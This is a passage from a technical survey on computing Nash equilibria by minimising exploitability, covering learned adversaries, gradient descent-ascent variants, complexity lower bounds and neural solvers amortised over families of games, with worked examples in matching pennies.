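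For any *η*, the gradient with the deviations held fixed is *η*(*p*, *q*) + (−*q*, *p*). Descending the first part moves the profile towards the origin, and descending the second moves it around the origin, so it spirals. Combining a weak adversary with the envelope shortcut therefore brings back some of the cycling that the min-max formulation should prevent.

Keeping the second term requires second derivatives of the payoffs, because the one-step deviation already contains a gradient. The formula only needs the product of the second-derivative matrix with one vector, so Raghunathan and his co-authors approximate that product with the difference between two nearby gradients instead of computing the whole matrix. The approximation is exact for quadratic payoffs. Their convergence proof also covers other payoffs, provided that the error is always smaller than the gradient itself by a fixed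 factor.

The shortcut adds little error when the best response is nearly exact. For smooth payoffs, the sampling paper bounds the mean squared error of the generator's gradient by the sum of two terms. One is proportional to the mean squared error of the best response, and the other comes from sampling noise and is inversely proportional to the number of samples. The paper's algorithm sets a separate tolerance for the best responses at each generator step, so early responses can be rough and later ones more precise.

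### An experiment with weaker adversaries

The paper on the equilibrium solver that serves a whole family of games tested how much the adversary's quality matters. The tests used finite games, where an exact best response is available for comparison. GAMUT, a software library that generates test games, supplied 2,000 games in each of five classes, all with two players, 300 actions per player and payoffs scaled between 0 and 1. In each class, 200 games were set aside for validation and 100 for testing.

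In the Bertrand oligopoly, firms set prices and the firm with the lowest price serves the whole market. In the traveller's dilemma, both players request a sum of money and the lower request determines what both are paid. The other classes were majority voting, grab the dollar and war of attrition. In the last two, players choose when to act.

The generator was the same each time, a network with four hidden layers of 1,024 units. It trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 50 games, against one of four adversaries:

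- the exact best response;
- a softmax of the expected payoffs with a scale of 100;
- a softmax with a scale of 10;
- a trained network with a single linear layer, followed by a softmax with a scale of 1.

The measure was normalised exploitability, a profile's exploitability divided by the average over the action space, so a score of 1 is no better than average. With the exact adversary, the generator came close to an equilibrium in Bertrand oligopoly and the traveller's dilemma. In those two classes, its results got much worse on both training and test games as the adversary became less precise. In the other three classes, the network was good enough.

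The team's explanation is that the network had difficulty learning to put all its probability on one action, which these two classes seem to require. The rules of the games make this plausible. The best reply to a rival's price is usually to undercut it slightly, and prices a little lower are almost as good. If the payoff falls by 1/300 with each further step down, a softmax with a scale of 10 still gives an action 30 steps down about a third of the best action's probability. With a scale of 100, the same drop takes three steps. A response spread over many prices misses small gains, which are the only gains left near an equilibrium.

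The experiment is a controlled test of response quality, since a table of this size doesn't require a learned adversary. It used only one very simple network, and a larger one might have learned better responses. It does show that the same adversary can be adequate for one class of games and useless for another, depending partly on the game's rules.

### Learned responses

In larger games, the adversary may have neither a table nor a concave problem to solve. The deviation can instead be trained by gradient ascent while the generator descends, but on the product payoff of matching pennies this makes the profile circle the equilibrium. Martin and Sandholm attribute the failure to forgetting. Whenever *q* changes sign, the adversary must move *p*′ from one end of its range to the other, and it has to relearn the old answer when the sign changes back. Both versions of their ApproxED method keep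 what the adversary has learned.

The first version trains a neural network as a response function that maps profiles to deviations. The generator adjusts the profile to lower ψ, while training adjusts the network's weights to raise it. In matching pennies, *p*′ = tanh(*wq*) with a large weight *w* is nearly the best response whether *q* is positive or negative, so the network doesn't need to learn a new response when *q* changes sign. The generator's gradient includes the path through the network, which makes sense because the responses are poor early in training. If the players' strategies are themselves neural networks, the response function takes their parameters as input.

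The second version keeps an ensemble of candidate responses for each player. At every step it evaluates all the candidates against the current profile, and the generator descends against each player's best candidate. In matching pennies, two candidates, *p*′ = 1 and *p*′ = −1, are enough to give player 1 an exact best response, since the larger of *q* and −*q* is |*q*|.

If only the best candidate is trained, and the same candidate is best against every profile that comes up, the others never change and the ensemble is no better than a single response. Martin and Sandholm observed this in some games, so they train all the candidates with weights that depend on rank. In an ensemble of ten, the best gets full weight and the worst gets a tenth of it. The weights depend only on the order of the payoffs, so rescaling the payoffs doesn't change them. Double oracle methods also keep a set of responses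 for each player, but they freeze each response and add new ones, whereas ApproxED keeps training a fixed number.

Martin and Sandholm compared both versions with about ten gradient methods, including descent on the gradient-based Nikaido-Isoda function. They ran 64 trials of each experiment. The response network had one hidden layer of 32 units, and the ensembles had ten candidates per player. They report the results as curves and draw these conclusions from them:

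| Game | Result for both versions of ApproxED |
|---|---|
| Product payoff *pq* | fastest to converge |
| Rock paper scissors with three and four actions | fastest |
| Matching pennies with two players | fastest |
| Matching pennies with three players | converged; the rest diverged |
| Shapley's game (two players, three actions) | converged; the rest diverged |
| Kuhn poker with two and three players | fastest |
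| Security game, with a defender placing one or two points near an attacker's point | best |
| GANs on four small artificial data sets | closest match to the real data |

The results on three-player matching pennies and Shapley's game are the most telling, because simple learning rules are known to fail on both. Shapley designed his game so that repeatedly responding to the opponent's past play never converges. In three-player matching pennies, the first player wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first.

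The comparison covers only small games. Martin and Sandholm left out specialised algorithms for finite games, such as counterfactual regret minimization. They acknowledge that these algorithms might do better, but say they do not carry over readily to continuous actions. They also left out a method by Goktas and Greenwald that takes several ascent steps for each generator step. The experiments therefore don't show whether a learned response is better than one computed afresh with more ascent steps.

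In theory, the profile converges to an equilibrium if exploitability is convex, the generator's step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the learned responses' shortfall relative to true best responses shrinks quickly enough. Neither the network nor the ensemble is guaranteed to meet the last condition. The convergence argument also applies to a generator gradient in which the responses are held fixed, whereas the response-function version differentiates through them.

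The main options for games with a single move compare as follows.

| Adversary | Work at each step | Accuracy | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action in a payoff table | one pass through the table | exact | finite games with a manageable table |
| Softmax over the table | one pass through the table | depends on the scale and the number of actions | the same games, if the response must be smooth |
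| Concave program | one optimisation per player | as close as the solver is run | continuous actions with concave payoffs |
| One gradient step | one gradient per player, and extra derivatives for the generator | local gains only | smooth payoffs and unbounded actions |
| Response function | one run and one update of a network | no guarantee | large games in which responses change abruptly |
| Ensemble | one payoff evaluation per candidate | that of the best candidate | games with a few distinct types of response |

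### Randomised strategies over continuous actions

With continuous actions, an equilibrium may require players to randomise over infinitely many choices. In the Glicksberg–Gross game, two players choose numbers between 0 and 1, and the only equilibrium has each player choose a number below *t* with probability (4/π) arctan √*t*. Martin and Sandholm represent such a strategy with a network that turns random noise into an action. The adversary's task is easier because, as in finite games, some single action is always a best response, even to a randomised strategy. In their tests, ApproxED converged fastest on this game.

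Some recent methods for these games train without an adversary. *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (Martin and Sandholm, 2025) considers games with a continuum of players, such as a market with countless small firms. A single network represents the entire strategy profile by taking a description of a player, plus noise if the player needs to randomise, and returning that player's strategy.

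The usual gradient method fails when the players share one network. In a two-player zero-sum game, their gradients would cancel and the shared parameters would not change. The program therefore copies the network, picks a player at random, takes that player's strategy from the copy and everyone else's from the original, and differentiates the player's payoff with respect to the copy's parameters alone. As in ψ, it evaluates a profile in which one player deviates and the others keep their strategies. The gradient matches the ascent step in the gradient-based Nikaido-Isoda function, but here the network adopts the deviation instead of being trained to reduce the gain from it.

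When payoffs jump, as they do in an auction when one bid overtakes another, the method can estimate the gradient from payoffs at randomly perturbed strategies. In the experiments, which included Cournot competition and a game in which players seek valuable but uncrowded locations, regret fell towards zero within 9 to 14 minutes on one graphics processor. The program computes best responses only to measure this regret. It divides the players and their possible actions into grids and searches for the best action on the grid. Simultaneous gradient steps can cycle even in matching pennies, and Martin and Sandholm leave open how widely their method converges.

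Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians*, also train without an adversary, in two-player zero-sum games. Each strategy is a weighted mixture of bell curves, and the program learns their weights, centres and widths by self-play. To prevent cycling, it penalises the distance between the current strategy and an earlier version, called the magnet, which it moves forward from time to time. The paper proves that with a single bell curve of fixed width σ, the magnet settles at a profile with an exploitability of at most σ²(*M*₁ + *M*₂)/2 if the payoff is concave for one player and convex for the other. *M*₁ and *M*₂ bound how sharply the payoff curves in each player's action. If the width is 0.1 and both bounds are 1, the exploitability is at most 0.01.

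They leave out best responses to save computation, since methods that train them typically need hundreds. Policy-space response oracles, for example, add a newly trained best response in every round. In games with several moves, the newer method matched or beat the final strategies of these oracles with 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples. The older method came closer to the equilibrium in the Glicksberg–Gross game because it adds another bell curve in each round, while the newer method's mixture has a fixed number of them.

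Kubíček and colleagues still need best responses to evaluate the result. In the larger games, they train these responses with reinforcement learning. In some of these games, the learned response did worse than the strategy it was supposed to exploit, so the estimated exploitability was negative, which is impossible for the true value.

Other researchers keep the explicit best response and try to make it more expressive. *DiffFP* (2025) builds on fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly responds to the opponent's past play. It uses diffusion models to represent these responses in continuous-action games.

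## Choosing a gradient descent-ascent method

If the generator and the adversary both learn by gradient steps, each one's steps change the gradient that the other follows. The generator moves the profile *a* down the gradient of ψ, the adversary moves the deviations *b* up it, and the two can cycle without converging. This happens even in matching pennies, where ψ is convex in *a* and concave in *b* and efficient methods exist. The order and size of the steps therefore decide whether training converges.

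### Update rules in matching pennies

The simplest rule is for both sides to step at the same time with the same step size *η*. With ψ = *p*′*q* − *pq*′, the updates are

*p* ← *p* + *ηq*′, *q* ← *q* − *ηp*′, *p*′ ← *p*′ + *ηq*, *q*′ ← *q*′ − *ηp*.

Here *p* and *q*′ affect only each other, and so do *q* and *p*′. After one step, *p*² + *q*′² becomes

(*p* + *ηq*′)² + (*q*′ − *ηp*)² = (1 + *η*²)(*p*² + *q*′²),

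because the cross terms cancel. The other pair grows by the same factor. With *η* = 0.1 the sum of the four squares rises by 1% per step. The four numbers circle the origin about once every 63 steps and double their distance from it in about 139. A smaller step slows this outward spiral but cannot reverse it. The limits at −1 and 1 eventually stop the growth, but the profile goes on circling.

Having the adversary step first and the generator then use the new deviations does not help much. The quantity *q*² + *p*′² + *ηqp*′ then stays constant, as does a similar one for the other pair, so the iterates move around fixed ellipses.

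Extragradient methods take a trial step, compute the gradients there, and use those gradients to take the real step from the original point. In matching pennies, this multiplies the sum of squares by (1 − *η*²)² + *η*² = 1 − *η*² + *η*⁴, which is 0.9901 at *η* = 0.1, so the iterates spiral inward. If the profile is (0.4, 0.2) and both deviations are zero, a simultaneous step leaves the profile unchanged, because the generator's gradient is zero when the deviations are zero. The extragradient trial step moves the deviations to 0.02 and −0.04, and the real step uses these to move the profile to (0.396, 0.198).

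When the squared distance to the equilibrium shrinks by about 1% per step, cutting the distance a hundredfold takes about 926 steps. Convergence is fastest at *η*² = 1/2, where each step multiplies the squared distance by 0.75 and the same reduction takes about 32 steps. The method diverges when *η* > 1.

If the adversary instead computes an exact best response before every generator step, the generator descends φ = |*p*| + |*q*| and the circling stops. The slope in each coordinate is 1 or −1 no matter how close the equilibrium is, so steps of a fixed size move the profile equally far each time and it overshoots. From (0.4, 0.2) with steps of 0.15, it goes to (0.25, 0.05), (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.05, 0.05), then alternates between the last two points forever. Smaller steps leave a smaller error but take longer to approach the equilibrium. Steps that shrink over time remove the error, but progress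 keeps slowing.

### Smoothing the objective

The chattering comes from the sharp tip of the exploitability surface, and the distance penalty introduced in the last section rounds it off. Goktas and Greenwald define

ψ_α(*a*, *b*) = ψ(*a*, *b*) − (*α*/2)‖*a* − *b*‖², φ_α(*a*) = max over *b* of ψ_α(*a*, *b*).

The penalty does not change the solutions if each player's payoff is concave in their own strategy. The regularised exploitability φ_α is never negative, because the adversary can choose *b* = *a*, which makes both terms zero. At an equilibrium ψ(*a*, *b*) is at most zero for every *b*, so φ_α is zero there. Conversely, suppose φ_α(*a*) = 0 but some deviation *c* has positive cumulative regret ψ(*a*, *c*). If the adversary moves only a fraction *t* of the way from *a* to *c*, the regret is at least *t*ψ(*a*, *c*) by concavity, while the penalty is (*α*/2)*t*²‖*c* − *a*‖². For small enough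 *t* the regret exceeds the penalty, so φ_α(*a*) would be positive, a contradiction.

This argument fails without concavity. If a player's payoff is the square of the number they choose, deviating from 0 to *b*ᵢ raises the payoff by *b*ᵢ² and incurs a penalty of (*α*/2)*b*ᵢ². When *α* is above 2, the penalty exceeds the gain for every nonzero *b*ᵢ, so φ_α is zero at 0, even though 0 is the player's worst choice.

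Goktas and Greenwald's parametric Moreau envelope theorem gives the gradient. A Moreau envelope is the smooth function that results from optimizing another function with a squared-distance penalty around a given point. It is "parametric" here because ψ itself also depends on that point. If *b*\*(*a*) is the adversary's unique best choice under the penalty, then

∇φ_α(*a*) = ∇ₐψ(*a*, *b*\*(*a*)) − *α*(*a* − *b*\*(*a*)),

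and this gradient changes at a rate of at most ℓ + ℓ²/*α*, where ℓ is the corresponding limit for the gradient of ψ_α.

In matching pennies with *α* = 1, the best deviations from (0.4, 0.2) are 0.6 and −0.2. The first part of the gradient is (−*q*′, *p*′) = (0.2, 0.6). Subtracting (−0.2, 0.4) for the second part gives (0.4, 0.2), which points straight away from the equilibrium at the origin. A step of size *η* multiplies the profile by 1 − *η*/*α*, so the steps become shorter as the profile approaches the equilibrium.

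This holds only while the deviations stay between −1 and 1. With *α* = 0.1, the penalised deviations from (0.4, 0.2) hit their limits and φ_α is 0.51, which is much closer to the true exploitability of 0.6 than the 0.1 obtained with *α* = 1. However, the rounded region is smaller and ten times as sharply curved as with *α* = 1, so the step size within it must stay below 0.2. A small *α* therefore keeps the objective close to exploitability but forces the generator to move slowly near the end.

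Smoothness alone does not make simultaneous steps converge. The gradient formula assumes that *b* is the best deviation from the current profile, and the penalty does harm when *b* lags behind. With *α* = 1, *η* = 0.1 and both deviations at zero, the profile (0.4, 0.2) moves to (0.44, 0.22), because the generator can lower ψ_α by moving away from *b*. With equal steps, the sum of squares in the long run grows by a factor of 1 + *η*² per step, the same as without the penalty. If the adversary's step is 0.5 and the generator's stays at 0.1, the distance eventually shrinks by about 19% per step. The method converges here as long as the adversary's step exceeds about 0.11. Methods with such unequal steps are called two-timescale descent-ascent. The alternative is for the adversary to take many steps for each generator step.

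### Two algorithms with guarantees

Goktas and Greenwald propose one algorithm of each kind: extragradient steps on ψ, and a nested loop on ψ_α. In extragradient descent ascent, each iteration goes as follows:

1. Take a trial step from the current pair, down in *a* and up in *b*, and project the result back onto the allowed strategies.
2. Compute both gradients at the trial pair.
3. Return to the original pair, take the real step with the new gradients, and project again.

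The guarantee requires ψ to be convex in *a* and concave in *b*, and a step size below 1/ℓ, where ℓ now limits how fast the gradient of ψ itself can change. After *T* iterations, the average *ā* of the profiles and the average *b̄* of the deviations satisfy

max over *b* of ψ(*ā*, *b*) − min over *a* of ψ(*a*, *b̄*) ≤ *d*ℓ/*T*,

where *d* is the largest squared distance from the starting pair to any other allowed pair. (The paper prints a maximum in place of the minimum.) The subtracted term is never positive, since *a* = *b̄* makes ψ zero, so the exploitability of *ā* is also at most *d*ℓ/*T*. Reaching an exploitability of ε therefore takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, and no method that uses only gradients can do better on this whole class of problems.

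In matching pennies, ℓ is 1, and *d* is 5.4 when starting from (0.4, 0.2) with zero deviations, so the theorem guarantees an exploitability of 0.01 after 540 steps. With *η* = 0.7, the latest profile reaches this within 29 steps. But the general guarantee is for the average profile. Averaging makes sense for probabilities or prices, but averaging the weights of two neural networks usually gives a poor network.

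If ψ also curves strongly in both *a* and *b*, the error falls geometrically and even plain descent-ascent converges. The speed depends on the condition numbers κₐ and κ_b, the ratios of the greatest to the least curvature on each side. According to *Near-Optimal Single-Loop Predictor–Corrector Extragradient Method for Strongly Convex–Strongly Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026), plain descent-ascent needs a number of steps proportional to κₐκ_b, while extragradient needs a number proportional to the larger of κₐ and κ_b. If both are 100, plain descent-ascent needs 10,000 steps and extragradient needs 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

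The nested algorithm, augmented descent ascent, applies when ψ is not convex in *a*. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Move *a* one step down the gradient of ψ_α, using the current *b*, and project.
2. Reset *b* to zero.
3. Take a fixed number of steps in *b* up the gradient of ψ_α, with the new *a*, projecting after each, and keep the last result.

The theorem covers all smooth games in which each player's payoff is concave in their own strategy, but its guarantee is weaker. It bounds the squared length of the projected gradient, which measures how far one projected step would move the profile. After T outer iterations, the smallest value so far is at most proportional to 1/T, plus an error that depends on the accuracy of the inner loop. With enough iterations and an accurate inner loop, some profile along the way is therefore nearly a stationary point of φ_α. The last profile may not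 be, and even a nearly stationary profile may have high exploitability.

Anyone who implements this algorithm should correct three errors. The theorem requires an outer step larger than 2/(ℓ + ℓ²/*α*), but the proof requires a smaller one. Matching pennies supports the proof's condition, since at *α* = 1 a step of 3 moves (0.4, 0.2) to (−0.8, −0.4), twice as far from the origin. The printed inner update also has the wrong sign on the penalty, so it would push *b* away from *a*. Finally, the proof first has the inner error shrink by a factor of 1 − *α*/ℓ per step, but then uses *α*/ℓ instead. If *α*/ℓ is 0.1, each inner step leaves 90% of the error instead of 10%, so the inner loop needs about 22 times as many steps as the theorem states. The number of steps still grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy.

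### How the algorithms performed

Goktas and Greenwald tested their algorithms on pseudo-games, in which the players' choices limit each other. They compared the algorithms with the accelerated mirror-prox quadratic penalty method (AMPQP), the only earlier method with a proven convergence rate for such problems. AMPQP turns the shared limits into penalties.

In one set of games, each player wanted the sum of everyone's actions to be close to their own target, subject to a shared linear limit. These games are monotone, and AMPQP's guarantee covers them. All three methods reached an equilibrium, but AMPQP reached a different one from the other two. The nested algorithm was the fastest and extragradient the slowest. In these runs, exploitability rose before falling to zero.

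The other set consisted of two-player general-sum games. Each payoff was a product of the two players' actions weighted by a matrix, and the actions together had to stay within a ball. AMPQP failed to converge in 93 of 100 runs, though it often came very close to an equilibrium. Goktas and Greenwald found that their own algorithms also failed from many starting points, so they restarted each one from new random points until it converged. This took an average of 11 restarts for extragradient and 10 for the nested algorithm.

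The comparison was uneven because the second set of games lies outside AMPQP's guarantee and the paper reports no restarts for AMPQP. If restarts are independent and the games are about equally hard, an average of 11 restarts means that roughly one run in 12 (about 8%) succeeds, and an average of 10 means roughly one in 11 (about 9%). These rates are hardly better than AMPQP's 7%, so the evidence does not show that the new algorithms are more reliable on these games when each method gets one attempt.

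The methods also did different amounts of work. Each produced 50 iterates, but the nested algorithm ran 50 inner steps for every iterate, so it used 51 gradients per iterate while extragradient used four. Its advantage would shrink or vanish if the methods were compared by total computation. AMPQP also has an inner routine, which grew 5% longer at each iteration. The paper gives the nested algorithm's outer step in the second set as ‖*Q*‖ + ‖*Q*‖²/*α*, where *Q* is the payoff matrix. That is the reciprocal of a sensible step, so either the text or the runs must be wrong.

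### Doing without the inner loop

A nested method uses most of its gradients to refine deviations that the next generator step makes partly obsolete. *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (Zhang, Xu and So, 2026) sets out how many gradients it takes to avoid this. The table gives the number of gradients each method needs to bring the length of the gradient below ε, omitting constants and logarithms. The methods measure stationarity in slightly different ways. Here κ is the condition number in *b*, which for regularised exploitability is about ℓ/*α*.

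| Method | Loops | Objective concave in *b* | Objective strongly concave in *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-timescale descent-ascent | single | 1/ε⁶ | κ²/ε² |
| Smoothed descent-ascent | single | 1/ε⁴ | κ/ε² |
| Proximal-point method | nested | 1/ε³ | √κ/ε² |
| Moving-centre extragradient (2026) | single | 1/ε³ | √κ/ε² |

The penalty in φ_α makes the objective strongly concave in *b*, so the last column applies to an equilibrium solver. In an ordinary min-max problem, a penalty of this kind changes the solution, so the user must weaken it as the required accuracy rises. Equilibrium computation is an exception, because a penalty centred on *a* does not move the zeros.

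Goktas and Greenwald compare their nested rate, log(1/ε)/ε, with 1/ε⁶ for existing methods, but their ε limits the *square* of the gradient's length. For the length itself, their rate is log(1/ε)/ε². The table shows the same power of ε for two-timescale descent-ascent once the objective is strongly concave, so the remaining difference is the dependence on κ. If *α* is a tenth of ℓ, κ² is 100 and √κ is about 3.

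Zhang and colleagues' new method adds a second penalty, on the distance between the generator's variables and a reference point called the centre. The penalty is strong enough to make the problem convex on the generator's side, so there is a single saddle point. Nested methods nearly solve this problem before they move the centre. The new method takes one extragradient step towards the saddle point, with momentum on the adversary's side, and moves the centre immediately. Moving the centre shifts the saddle point, but Zhang and colleagues prove that the progress from the move makes up for the extra error in following the saddle point. Each iteration needs at most three gradients. They also prove that no method that builds each new point from gradients already collected can improve on the new method's main terms.

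*A Single-Loop Regularized Newton Method for Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Ma, Xiao and Zhang, 2026) presents a method that uses second derivatives without an inner loop. It needs about 1/ε^1.5 iterations, the same as the nested versions, and speeds up near a solution. The second derivatives are practical to compute for small games but require a lot of computation for large networks.

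A solver that trains on random samples of games unavoidably has noisy gradients, which weaken the case for the simplest single-loop method, gradient descent-ascent. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (2026) finds that this method falls short of the best attainable rate in the nonconvex-PŁ setting, even when the user tunes the step sizes and their ratio to the problem.

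### Stationary points that are not equilibria

In the non-convex case, all these rates are for reaching a stationary point, which need not be an equilibrium. We already saw an example in the coordination game, at the top of the hump in its exploitability. That point is a saddle, so a small disturbance would dislodge the profile. A local minimum with positive exploitability is worse because a small disturbance would not dislodge the profile from it.

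Suppose that two players choose numbers between −1 and 1, that player 1 receives *a*₁(0.5 + *a*₂²) and that player 2 receives *a*₁*a*₂. Player 1 does best with *a*₁ = 1 whatever player 2 does, and player 2's best response to this is *a*₂ = 1, so (1, 1) is the only equilibrium. Each payoff is linear in the player's own number, so the theorem for the nested algorithm applies. With *α* = 1, the regularised exploitability near the origin is

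φ_α = ½[(0.5 + *a*₂²)² + *a*₁²].

This has a local minimum at (0, 0), where its value is 0.125 and player 1 could gain 0.5 by switching to 1. A generator that starts at (0.3, 0.3) and takes small steps moves to the origin and stays there. The unregularised exploitability has a local minimum at the same point. Raising *a*₁ a little lowers player 1's possible gain at a rate of 0.5 but raises player 2's at a rate of 1, so the sum goes up even though the change is in the right direction.

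Goktas and Greenwald remark that a stationary point *a* is an approximate equilibrium with error φ(*a*), but the same is true of every profile. In this example the error is 0.5.

Their algorithm does find an equilibrium if φ_α is invex, meaning that every stationary point is a global minimum, but this is hard to check in advance for a given game. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition is stronger. It requires half the squared gradient norm to be at least a fixed multiple *μ* of the gap between the current value and the minimum. Matching pennies satisfies it near the equilibrium with *μ* = 1/*α*. Under this condition, the exploitability of the last profile falls geometrically, down to a floor set by the inner loop. The game with the false minimum violates the condition because the gradient vanishes at the origin, where the value is 0.125.

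The PŁ result relies on accurate inner responses. *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (2026) shows that such conditions are not enough to make descent-ascent converge by itself.

GAN researchers met a related problem with local Nash equilibria, profiles from which no player gains by a *small* change of strategy. Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*, point out that these can be arbitrarily far from true equilibria. In a finite game with mixed strategies, every local equilibrium is a true one, because a player with a profitable action can always gain by shifting a little probability towards it. Even in these games, however, exploitability can be stationary at a profile that is not a local equilibrium. At the top of the hump in the coordination game, each player can gain by a small change,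 yet the total of the possible gains is stationary.

Oliehoek and colleagues treat a GAN as a finite zero-sum game, which it is because a computer stores each weight with finite precision. Their method keeps a small set of networks for each side instead of taking small steps. It finds the equilibrium mixture over these sets by linear programming, trains new responses to the mixture and adds them to the sets. It repeats this until the new responses gain nothing. If both sides can find responses within ε of the best, the result is an equilibrium to within ε. The linear program restricts the method to two-player zero-sum games, and the accuracy of the result depends on the quality of the responses.

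### Payoffs that are not concave

The guarantees so far require each player's payoff to be concave in their own strategy, which makes ψ concave in *b*. This always holds for mixed strategies in finite games, but generally fails when the strategies are the weights of a neural network. ψ is then neither convex in *a* nor concave in *b*, and several results from 2026 show that even stationary points, pairs (*a*, *b*) from which neither side can improve by a small step, are hard to compute in the worst case.

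Researchers had known since 2021 that finding such points is PPAD-hard if the two sides' choices limit each other. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved the same when each side chooses freely from its own range. They trace the difficulty to the lack of a potential function, a single function that decreases at every step. Such a function keeps ordinary gradient descent from returning to an earlier point. Descent-ascent generally lacks one, which fits its tendency to cycle.

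That result depends on the assumption that PPAD problems have no fast algorithms. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound without this assumption, for any algorithm that learns about the objective only by querying its value and gradient at chosen points. In the worst case, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of variables, even if the allowed error ε shrinks only polynomially with the number of variables and the algorithm has unlimited computing time between queries. For ordinary non-convex minimization, about 1/ε² queries are enough.

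Even simple min-max problems can be hard. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved PPAD-hardness for quadratic objectives in which each variable appears in at most three terms. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that even with one variable per side, the problem is at least as hard as any in CLS, the class that contains the search for stationary points in ordinary minimization. They also proved that a deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries. For two variables this is a mild limit, since it amounts to some 10,000 queries at ε = 10⁻⁸, but it rules out deterministic methods whose query count grows only with the number of digits required.

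These theorems concern general objectives, and ψ has a special form, so one might hope that exploitability escapes them. It does not. Take any function *f*(*x*, *y*) and let player 1 choose *x* to minimize it and player 2 choose *y* to maximize it. The cumulative regret of this zero-sum game is

ψ = *f*(*x*, *y*′) − *f*(*x*′, *y*).

The generator lowers the first term through *x*, and the adversary raises it through *y*′. So at a stationary point of ψ, (*x*, *y*′) is a stationary point of *f*. A method that always found stationary points of ψ would therefore also solve the hard problems.

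These are worst-case results, like the PPAD-hardness of Nash equilibria, so training may still succeed on the games a user cares about. But they imply that no choice of step sizes or loops will make descent-ascent reliable for arbitrary smooth payoffs. A guarantee requires concave payoffs or some other structure in the game.

### No-regret learning

Two-player zero-sum games have an established alternative that needs no adversary. Each player runs an online learning algorithm that keeps their regret over time low. The average profile then has low exploitability, because its exploitability equals the sum of the two regrets divided by the number of rounds *T*.

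An algorithm that guards against any opponent can have regret that grows like √*T*, which gives an exploitability of order 1/√*T*. Two learners that use suitable algorithms do better against each other. In games whose payoffs are linear in each player's own strategy, such as matching pennies, the method in *A Simple and Unified Method for Gradient-Variation Regret* (Yu and Zhao, 2026) keeps the sum of their regrets below a constant. The average profile's exploitability then falls as 1/*T*, the same order as for extragradient descent ascent.

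Yu and Zhao add a penalty on how far a player moves from the previous round's strategy. The resulting bound on a player's regret increases with the changes in that player's gradients and decreases with the player's own movement. One player's gradients change only because the other moves, so these two effects cancel when the players' bounds are added. If the opponent does not follow the algorithm, the player's regret is still at most of order √*T*. Exploitability minimization has no such guarantee, because it produces a profile only at the end of training and is not a method for playing against a live opponent.

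In general-sum games and games with more than two players, low regret doesn't guarantee low exploitability. It leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices may depend on each other and which can be far from any Nash equilibrium. Exploitability still measures how much players could gain by changing strategy on their own, but minimizing it may end in a local minimum that isn't an equilibrium.

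A method can also meet one of the two aims without the other when the payoffs change from round to round. In *Online Min-Max Optimization*, Vyas and Bullins (2026) study zero-sum games of this kind and look for the saddle point of the total payoff over all rounds. They construct a sequence of games in which a standard measure, designed to keep each player's regret low, stays bounded while the players' average strategies remain a fixed distance from that saddle point. If every round's payoff curves strongly in each player's strategy, the average strategies of plain descent-ascent with steps that shrink as 1/*t* do approach the saddle point, and their squared distance from it falls as (log *T*)/*T* over *T* rounds. This guarantee does not cover matching pennies, which has no such curvature.

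## Training one generator for a whole family of games

The algorithms in the last section solve each game separately and reuse nothing from one game to the next. A generator can instead be a neural network that takes a description of a game and returns a profile. Training then takes most of the computation, and solving a new game takes a single pass through the network. Researchers call this amortisation because the computation used in training is spread over many games.

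Matching pennies becomes a family of games if player 1 pays player 2 a fee *t* for playing heads and receives *t* for playing tails, where *t* is between −1 and 1. Player 1's expected payoff is then *pq* − *tp* = *p*(*q* − *t*), and player 2's is the negative of that. Player 1 randomises only if *q* = *t*, and player 2 only if *p* = 0, so the equilibrium is (0, *t*) when −1 < *t* < 1. The exploitability of a profile (*p*, *q*) is |*q* − *t*| + |*p*| + *pt*. A generator for the family has to learn a function that takes *t* and returns (0, *t*), whereas a solver for one game only has to find a single point in the square.

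Training minimises the average exploitability over the training games. A network with a low average may still do badly on particular games, especially ones unlike those it was trained on.

### Why the training data contain no solved games

Supervised learning, in which a network learns to reproduce equilibria that a standard solver has found for many games, has two drawbacks. Each label requires solving a hard problem, and the labels can contradict one another. For one game of chicken, the label might have player 1 dare and player 2 give way, while the label for an almost identical game has the reverse. A network that minimises squared error would output the average, with each player daring half the time. Against such an opponent, giving way earns −2.5 and daring earns −4.5, so the mixture earns −3.5 and each player could gain 1 by always giving way. The exploitability, which is the sum of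 these gains, is 2, although both labels were exact equilibria.

Equilibrium labels cause problems even when every game has a single equilibrium. *Is Nash Equilibrium Approximator Learnable?* (Duan, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which player 2 has one action that is always best. Against that action, player 1 earns 0.5 from one action and 0.5 + *g* from the other, so the equilibrium jumps from the first to the second as *g* passes zero. A neural network's output usually changes gradually, so near the jump it is far from the label, even though the players lose very little. If the probability of the second action rises linearly from 0 to 1 as *g* goes from −0.01 to 0.01, player 1 can never gain more than 0.00125 by deviating. More generally, if no payoff changes by more than δ, the most a player can gain by deviating from a fixed strategy profile changes by at most 2δ.

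Exploitability is a better training loss than the distance to a labeled equilibrium because a program can compute it from the payoffs alone and it is zero at every equilibrium.

### The first neural solvers

Duan and colleagues trained a network to minimise the largest gain any player could make by changing strategy. Their games were finite, so training needed no adversary. They generated 20,000 games in each of the five classes from the experiment with weaker adversaries, keeping the same size and payoff range. They recorded how long standard methods took to match the network's accuracy on 200 unseen games. The network took less than half a second for all 200. Replicator dynamics, which repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that earn more than average, was the fastest alternative in four of the five classes.

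| Game class | Largest gain, random profile | Largest gain, network on unseen games | Time for replicator dynamics to match the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.26 | 0.000001 | 4.3 s |
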